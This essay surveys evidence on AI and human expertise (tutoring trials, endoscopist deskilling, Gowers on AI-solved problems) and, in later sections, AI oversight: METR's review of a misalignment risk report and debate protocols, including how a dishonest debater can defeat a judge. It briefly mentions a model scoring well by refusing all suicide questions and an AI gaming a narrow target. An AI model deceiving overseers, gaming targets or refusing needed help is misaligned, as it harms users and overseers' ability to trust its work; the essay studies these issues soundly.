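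*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Low-performing pupils used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Their version included Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches pupils without giving them the answers. The pupils' results rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The paper estimates that a full year of active participation would raise results by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 56% of the class. But Khan Academy had produced similar gains without AI.

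Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but few had a real conversation with it. Oreopoulos and Low report that the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested questions. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is ready for keen students who want to use it as a tutor, but that most students don't.

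The two trials differ in so many ways, including the software, the choice of pupils and the teachers' role, that nobody can attribute the different results to one cause. Still, the contrast suggests that a tutor that explains isn't enough by itself. In Sierra Leone, teachers made the tutor part of their lessons, and pupils mostly used it to understand things. The tutor in Tennessee also avoided giving away answers, but pupils had to decide to ask it for help. Oreopoulos and Low think the main obstacle is getting pupils to use such a tutor, since giving them access wasn't enough.

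### Do experts lose what they had?

Most of the evidence on how relying on AI affects people who already have a skill, rather than beginners, comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and used it on some days and not others. In the three months before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done on days without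 AI.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists came to rely on the AI and were less focused and motivated without it. The drop is large for such experienced doctors, but the study only compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The endoscopists may have been busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't rule out other differences between the patients.

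Another reason for caution is that the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on days when the AI was on, which is also lower than before the AI arrived. Lost skill alone could explain both drops only if it were so large that even the AI's help couldn't make up for it. That is possible, but a change in the patients is a simpler explanation. On days without AI, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination, the more worrying kind, hardly changed.

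A larger trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a growth at least 5 mm across.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
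|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. They kept a smaller improvement afterwards, but it almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the endoscopists, some of whom did far fewer examinations in the last stage than others. So there was no clear sign that they had learned anything lasting from the AI or lost any skill. The experienced endoscopists' performance didn't change significantly at any stage.

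Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so their results are less likely to differ because of rivalry between research groups. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. They suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once people have to work without AI again. But several of the inexperienced Norwegians did fewer than 30 examinations in the last stage, so the trial could easily have missed a small change in either direction.

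*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Some evidence also suggests that training with AI can help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six endoscopists, found that those who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who hadn't.

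Noticing a growth on a screen also differs from following a proof. An endoscopist who has become less attentive might recover simply by concentrating more, but a mathematician can't make up for never having learned a subject that way.

### Who will spend ten years learning?

Timothy Gowers thinks AI has already made it harder to train researchers. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) described giving the model some open problems from a paper by Mel Nathanson. They are about how many different totals you can get by adding two numbers from a set, where you may use the same number twice. For example, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 give five totals (0, 1, 2, 3 and 4), and 0, 1 and 3 give six (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6).

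If you add every pair of numbers in a set of *k* numbers, including each number with itself, you get at least 2*k* − 1 different totals and at most *k*(*k* + 1)/2. Nathanson had shown that every count in between is possible using whole numbers smaller than 2ᵏ, and he asked whether smaller numbers would be enough. In about 17 minutes, ChatGPT found a construction in which the largest number needed grows only in proportion to *k*². It replaced the powers of 2 in the set with a more compact component that mathematicians already knew.

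Gowers then asked about totals of more than two numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had found a method that also needed exponentially large numbers, and ChatGPT reduced them to a fixed power of *k*. ChatGPT came up with the key idea in less than an hour, and Rajagopal said he would have been very proud to find it after a week or two of thought. Gowers, who contributed no mathematics, judged that the result would make a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis.

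Supervisors used to give problems like these to students who were just starting research. A paper might list a dozen questions that its author had no time to think about, and some would turn out to be fairly easy. Solving one gave a student a new result and a lot of encouragement. If AI can solve such a problem in an afternoon, the problem no longer gives a student a way to contribute something new. Gowers adds that students can use AI too, so they need only prove something that AI can't prove without them. He also isn't sure that this applies outside his own field of combinatorics, where research tends to start from a specific question.

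Gowers argues that reading an AI's solutions isn't enough for students, because people who solve hard problems learn how problem-solving works in a way that they can't by reading other people's solutions. He expects people who have solved hard problems to be better at working with AI, just as people who are good at arithmetic are more likely to notice when a calculator's answer looks wrong. Shen and Tamkin found something similar with programmers, who seemed to learn to find mistakes by making some.

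Gowers went further in July, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*. He imagines a world without AI in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but nobody would know what to do with them, and reviving mathematics would take decades. He fears that AI could have a similar effect. If people no longer have a reason to spend years becoming experts, after a decade or two the literature could contain far more mathematics, with no community that understands it.

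Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, makes a related argument about institutions. A doctoral student takes years to train but may then produce research and teach others for thirty years. If an AI system can do in hours what the student does in three years, a university may sensibly buy more computing power and hire fewer students. Its output rises at first, but fewer people are later available to train new students and pass on what nobody writes down, such as a sense of when to trust a result. Jeannot worries that people will eventually lack the expertise to evaluate and correct the AI systems.

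An example shows how slowly such a loss would appear. Suppose a field has 300 experts, each of whom trains for ten years and then works for thirty. It needs ten new students a year to replace the experts who retire, but it starts taking only five. The number of experts stays at 300 for ten years, because students who started before the cut are still qualifying. It then falls by five a year, reaching 250 twenty years after the cut. At that point somebody may notice and go back to taking ten students a year. But they need ten years to train, so the number of experts still falls to 200, and it doesn't return to 300 until sixty years after the cut.

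### What chess and Go suggest

Chess is a counterexample to the fear that AI will stop people from becoming experts. Computers have been able to beat the world champion since 1997, yet people still devote their childhoods to the game. Dommaraju Gukesh, one of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas, became world champion in 2024 at 18, so machines have been better than people at chess for his whole life. People also kept playing Go professionally after AlphaGo, and their moves improved.

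This shows that people will spend ten years on something a machine does better. But chess players have incentives that researchers may not have. Tournaments ban computer help, so players need the skill themselves to win, and spectators want to watch people play. A company that needs a theorem probably doesn't care whether a person proved it.

Chess beginners can learn by playing each other even if a computer can already find the best move. Doctoral students, however, traditionally have to discover something new. Universities could change this requirement, for example by giving students problems that AI has already solved and hiding the solutions. They could also award doctorates partly for explaining a difficult AI result in an exam taken without AI.

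Like Tao, Gowers wants people to get more credit for explaining. He would give most of the credit for an AI's solution to the person who makes it understandable. Future mathematicians might choose the best parts of a vast AI-generated literature and write books about them, which would give people a reason to become experts even if they never prove a new theorem. But Gowers asks why an AI couldn't write the ideal textbook for each reader, and he has no firm answer.

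If it could, people might need much less than ten years to reach the frontier, but somebody would still have to want to learn the material. The number of subjects also matters, because chess needs one community of experts, while mathematics has many specialities, some with only a handful of people who know them well. Gowers says that mathematicians have already more or less forgotten some areas, which survive only in old papers that nobody reads. Mathematics could lose many more areas even if the subject as a whole stayed as popular as chess.

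### What nobody has measured

No study has followed researchers at the frontier for several years to see how AI affects what they can understand. The programmers took their quiz about an hour after they started, and the trial in Sierra Leone lasted eight weeks. The Tennessee trial lasted two years, but its participants were schoolchildren learning things their teachers already knew.

These studies also measure how well people work without AI, which isn't quite the same as how well they can learn from it. Someone might forget how to do long calculations by hand and still be very good at following a new idea. To measure learning directly, researchers could recruit doctoral students from departments with different rules about AI and test them when they arrive, since the departments may attract different people. Every year, the students would have a fixed number of hours to study an unfamiliar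 AI-generated proof with the same AI tutor. They would then explain the proof without AI, work out what fails if one of its assumptions changes, and use its main idea on another problem. If the students who relied most on AI learned less and less compared with the others, that would be good evidence that reliance weakens people's ability to learn from AI.

The results would arrive slowly. Gowers pointed out in May that someone starting a doctorate in the next academic year would finish in 2029 at the earliest, and he guessed that mathematical research would have changed beyond recognition by then.

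## Do humans need to understand, or is it enough to check?

If AI systems find things faster than people can understand them, people may still be able to check and use the findings. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains itself. You could ask it for a vaccine against a new virus, and the vaccine would work. They think most people would use its answers, and should. But perhaps nobody could explain why the vaccine works, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

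People disagree about how bad that would be. Some think a reliable check is enough, while others think the purpose of science and mathematics is understanding. People who work on AI safety also worry that real AI systems, unlike the oracle, can be wrong or pursue goals nobody intended.

### The case for checking

Medicine already relies heavily on checking. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly give some people a drug and others a dummy pill, then compare the two groups. If the trial is large and the people who took the drug do much better, the drug probably works, even if no one knows why. Most of us treat software similarly, relying on things like banking apps whose code we couldn't read.

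Mathematicians have also turned to machines when human checking failed. In 1998 Thomas Hales completed a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which says that the way greengrocers stack oranges is the most efficient possible. The proof relied on more than 100,000 lines of code. Referees spent years trying to verify it before giving up, exhausted, according to an essay in Boston Review. In 2003 Hales started a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every step, and his team finished 11 years later. He said it no longer mattered whether the referees thought the proof was correct. Since they hadn't been able to finish checking it, it's hard to see what mathematicians lost by giving the job to a computer.

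In physics, some of the most accurate systems no longer use explicit laws. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, give the example of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. Such models often beat programs that calculate from the equations for moving air, although they contain no explicit version of those equations. Forecasters can accept this because they can soon check a forecast against the actual weather.

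Shalyt and colleagues want AI systems to look for explicit theories, but they acknowledge that some future discoveries may depend on new kinds of mathematics that AI systems can communicate to each other and not to people. If so, trying to make the discoveries understandable might only slow progress. When the discovery is a treatment, people could die because of the delay.

Even Heidari and Mohseni, who are committed defenders of understanding, accept that a check can be enough to justify using something. They would let doctors use a treatment that had passed its trials, labeled as verified but not yet understood, while researchers worked on the explanation. In an emergency, they would even let researchers skip the work of understanding, provided that the stakes were exceptional and people had agreed to it through a democratic process.

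But a check can miss a harm that nobody thought to look for. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in these women's daughters, some still teenagers. A trial that ended when the babies were born could not have found this. Doctors might have missed it even if they had understood the drug much better, but someone who knew how hormones affect a developing body would have had a reason to keep following the children.

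Shalyt and colleagues also warn that if AI systems worked in a mathematics that no person could follow, people might not know when an important discovery had occurred. They suggest looking for signs such as how far a system had simplified its predictions. Such signs might show that the system had found something, but people would still have to decide what to do with it.

### Is understanding the point?

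In a 1994 essay, the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians shouldn't measure their progress by the number of theorems they prove. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes his comparison of this to printing out the first 10,000 primes. "What we are producing is human understanding," Thurston wrote. The Russian mathematician Yuri Manin said that a good proof is one "that makes us wiser", and the 25 Fields medallists who criticised the race to solve famous problems took much the same view.

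Thurston had himself produced results faster than a community could absorb them. As a young man he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He proved so much that within a couple of years other mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was "killing the field", but Thurston thought there was plenty left to discover. Collas takes this as a warning that too many results too quickly can drive away the people who would have come to understand them, even when every result is correct.

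Philosophers have made similar claims about science. Henk de Regt, for example, connects understanding with skill. He says scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the full calculation. Someone who understands gases knows that squeezing one will raise its pressure before she works out by how much. A neural network may predict the weather very accurately, but forecasters can't look at its weights and see roughly what will happen.

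Angela Potochnik starts from the false assumptions that scientists make on purpose, such as ignoring friction in physics or treating populations as infinitely large in biology. Scientists often keep these assumptions even when they could drop them, because a simpler picture makes an important pattern easier for a limited human mind to grasp. Potochnik concludes that science aims at human understanding, not only at accuracy.

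These arguments show that mathematicians and scientists value understanding, but they don't yet show that anyone needs it. Scientists may have kept their models simple partly because they couldn't calculate with complicated ones, and an AI system can. Thurston's experience shows that a field needs understanding to keep its people, but AI systems could go on proving theorems without it. Science has always aimed at understanding, but that doesn't settle whether it should continue to do so if answers become available without it.

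Heidari and Mohseni argue that one essential aim of science is "durable collective human understanding". By "durable" they mean that each generation passes on the ability to explain and contest claims. They think such understanding is valuable for its own sake, and also argue that a society needs it to notice and correct failures and to govern itself.

Someone who only wants the vaccine can reject the claim that understanding is valuable for its own sake. The claim may still be true, since people value music and friendship without having to show that they need them. But it is harder to defend when you ask a funder to pay for understanding old cures instead of finding new ones. Heidari and Mohseni admit this trade-off.

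Heidari and Mohseni's argument about self-government is stronger. They argue that even if an AI could predict exactly which research people would choose to fund, its prediction wouldn't replace their choice, just as a perfect prediction of an election wouldn't replace the election, because people form their values partly by arguing about them. This convinces me that people should make the decision, but it doesn't require every voter to understand the science, and voters never have. Voters need some people who do understand it and whom they can question, which is why Heidari and Mohseni accept depending on a human expert but not on an AI that nobody understands.

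People may also need to understand a theory to know where it stops working, a point Jeannot makes about theories that AI systems might produce. Suppose a network learns from experiments between 10 and 40 degrees that a reaction in a living cell speeds up as the temperature rises. It may predict that the reaction will be faster still at 70 degrees. A chemist who knows that the reaction depends on a protein, and that most proteins lose their shape when they get too hot, will expect the reaction to stop. A better network might also predict this, and then people would need the chemist only if they had reason to doubt the network.

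Heidari and Mohseni similarly accept that understanding would matter less as a safeguard if people could establish that AI systems were reliable and pursued the right ends, without relying on the systems' own reports. Understanding would still matter for its own sake and for self-government. Much of the argument that people need to understand AI systems therefore depends on whether they can trust those systems without understanding them.

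### What a check leaves out

Checking works best when people can state exactly what counts as success and test for it before anyone gets hurt. Outside mathematics, even defining success exactly is difficult.

Suppose a programmer proves that a hospital pump never delivers more than 5 milligrams of a painkiller in any hour. A pump that never delivers anything would pass, so she adds a requirement that the pump deliver a dose whenever someone presses the button, unless that would exceed the limit. Now a pump can pass even if it gives a sleeping patient a dose because her worried husband pressed the button. The proof also doesn't show whether 5 milligrams is safe for a patient who weighs 40 kilograms and has taken sleeping pills. Each proof is correct, but it covers only the requirements the programmer wrote down. She finds out what is missing because she knows what the pump is for and how painkillers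 affect breathing.

Developers can make the same mistake when they test AI models. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a test that scores models by how often they refuse to answer. A model that refused every question about suicide would score very well but give no help to people in a crisis.

Mathematicians also have an advantage in checking each other's work. Collas points out that anyone can check a published proof without asking the author's permission. Checking an experiment takes a laboratory and perhaps the same patients, and checking a company's claims about its AI model takes access that the company can withdraw.

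Some plans can't be fully checked early on because their most important effects appear years later. For example, an AI system might propose that junior doctors train for two years less and learn the rest at work, alongside a diagnostic system. After the first year, the health ministry can confirm that the plan has saved money and that diagnoses are as accurate as before, but it can't check whether these doctors will notice the diagnostic system's mistakes in 15 years, when many of the doctors who trained the old way will have retired. If they don't, training replacements will take another decade.

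The ministry could set an exact target, such as the share of correct diagnoses after 12 months, but this would measure only part of what the ministry cares about. An AI system that was very good at meeting targets might meet this one at the expense of the rest. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* describes the worst case as work that is hard to judge and expensive if it turns out to be bad. It adds that harder tasks are often harder to evaluate, so the problem may grow as AI systems become more capable.

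### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

AI systems have improved fastest at work that is easy to check, because developers can train them by rewarding correct answers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that jobs are easier to automate when their results are easier to verify, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. A program can score a million attempts at a coding problem, but scoring each attempt at a training plan for doctors would take 15 years, which is too long to be practical.

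Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI systems do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. To test whether AI agents could do open-ended research on AI, they gave the agents' papers to expert reviewers, who clearly rejected them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a similar difference. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI abilities, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

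The gap makes it risky to assume that a system is good at planning because it's brilliant at mathematics. But these results also show that people can still recognise bad open-ended work. Oversight will be harder if the gap closes and experts can't find faults in the research papers or plans that AI systems produce, because they won't know whether the work has no faults or they have missed them.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast society changes. They want safety to depend on a range of defences, not only on getting AI systems to pursue the right ends. They consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected of these defences. Their case for resilience is a useful reply to the claim that safety always requires understanding.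 A ministry that tried the new training in a few hospitals and kept the old courses running would survive a mistake it hadn't understood in advance. But resilience helps less against harms that are very large or can't be reversed.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. It raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model pursues ends its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

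Their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. So little of their reassurance came from checking the models or understanding them.

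The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed parts of it, though it removed nothing. This is a good example of what Collas says about access, since a company had to agree before outsiders could assess the evidence or publish their assessment.

Limited ability is a poor long-term safeguard, because models keep improving. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reported that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR warned that this might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger,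 that AI systems would speed up AI research. METR had far more access this time and again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. The blog post says the best task-based tests in this area were also no longer informative, because the models did so well on them.

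Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, people need another reason to trust it. They could try to understand the model itself, or at least each important proposal before acting on it. Shalyt and colleagues make a related point about physics, where it is harder to supervise models that predict without explaining, and harder to find where they fail. Nobody has time to understand everything, but Heidari and Mohseni suggest starting with findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, and with those that many other findings depend on.

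### Following just enough to judge

Jurors can reach a sensible verdict in a fraud case without being accountants, because they hear both sides and each side has an incentive to point out what the other has left out. Much research on scalable oversight similarly aims to help people follow an AI system's work well enough to judge it, even if they couldn't do it themselves.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having AI systems argue with each other. Two copies of a model give different answers to a question that a human judge can't answer alone. They take turns making short statements to defend their own answer or attack the other's. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the copy that won. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the best strategy, because a liar has to defend every part of a false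 story, while the opponent only has to expose one flaw.

Suppose the debaters give different totals for a list of a million numbers, and the judge doesn't have time to add up the list. The judge asks each debater for the totals of the first and second halves, and checks that the two add up to what that debater said before. Since the debaters disagree about the whole list, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about and asks them to divide it again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge looks it up. If one debater has been honest throughout, the judge now knows whose total was right.

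The judge hasn't learned anything else about the list. A method like this could keep people in charge without teaching them much, which is a drawback if you want them to keep learning from AI systems.

Irving and colleagues also showed that, in theory, debate can settle much harder questions than a judge could by reading a single argument. Suppose a debater says that White can force checkmate in ten moves. A written proof would have to cover every way Black could reply. With 30 possible replies each time, that could mean about 20 trillion lines of play. In a debate, one side plays White's moves and the other plays Black's, and the judge looks at the board after at most 19 moves. But this works only if both sides play perfectly. If Black's debater misses the one reply that saves the game, the judge will believe a false claim.

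### What happened when people judged debates

Early results with human judges were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people an argument for each of two answers to a difficult question about a text. Reading the arguments didn't help them choose the right answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues got much better results with longer debates between language models. The models had read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges hadn't read the story, but they could see short quotations from it that a program had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Weaker language models also judged more accurately with debate, improving from 48% to 76%. Judges of both kinds did better when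 the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, so in this experiment persuasiveness seems to have helped the honest side more.

Most of the judges in this experiment could probably have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story. But someone judging an AI system's research may have access to all the data and still not understand it.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this difference later in 2024, using weaker models to judge stronger ones. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same information but was less capable, debate sometimes worked better than letting the judge answer alone and sometimes didn't. This is less encouraging for scalable oversight, which is mostly about the second situation, although human judges might do better than the models did.

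In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the weaker of two chess players would score about one point in 11 games. The overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in their version of debate, but only 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, and it did worse still against stronger systems. The players were all AI models, so these results are limited evidence of how often a person would succeed. They suggest that how well people can oversee a more capable system depends a great deal on the task.

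### Claims that don't come apart

Debate depends on the assumption that a true claim can be broken into parts that a person can judge. A sum is the ideal case, because the parts are individual numbers and anyone can look one up. Even there, small chances of error can add up. If the judge had a 5% chance of making a mistake in each of the 20 rounds, the chance of making none would be only about 36%.

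The honest debater may also be unable to find the flaw in a false argument. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020. Suppose one debater says that a 600-digit number is prime. The other knows it isn't, because a quick test shows that the number has factors without showing what they are. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. At least one of these ten claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which, since finding a factor can take far longer than showing that one exists. If only one range contains a factor, the honest debater has a one in ten chance of guessing it. If the dishonest debater then divides the guessed range into ten as well, the chance of guessing right both times is one in a hundred.

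In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the quick test. For many questions there may be no such test, and the honest debater will know only that there is a mistake somewhere in a very long argument.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2025. One debater breaks the claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to identify the false one. They proved that an honest debater can then win without doing much more computation than its opponent. The proof assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. Nobody knows how many arguments that matter in practice meet this condition.

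Some explanations may make sense only when someone considers all their parts together, so a judge who looks at one part at a time could never assess them. The parts may also depend on facts that no judge has learned. In the eleventh century, for example, no judge would have known the facts behind a plan for an air conditioner, and an honest debater would have had to teach them first. And because a debater wins by convincing the judge, debate may not bring out what Christiano calls inaccessible information if neither debater gains by revealing it.

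A debate can break the plan to shorten doctors' training into smaller claims, but the judge can't check all of them. One debater could argue that doctors will lose the ability to work without AI, and cite the Polish endoscopists who found fewer growths on days without it. The other could cite the Norwegian endoscopists who showed no clear loss when the AI was gone. The judge can check that both studies exist, how many doctors took part, and whether anything else changed at the same time. But the judge can't look up how well doctors will work in 15 years. A good debate would leave the judge as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and that may be enough to justify trying the plan in a few hospitals instead of all of them.
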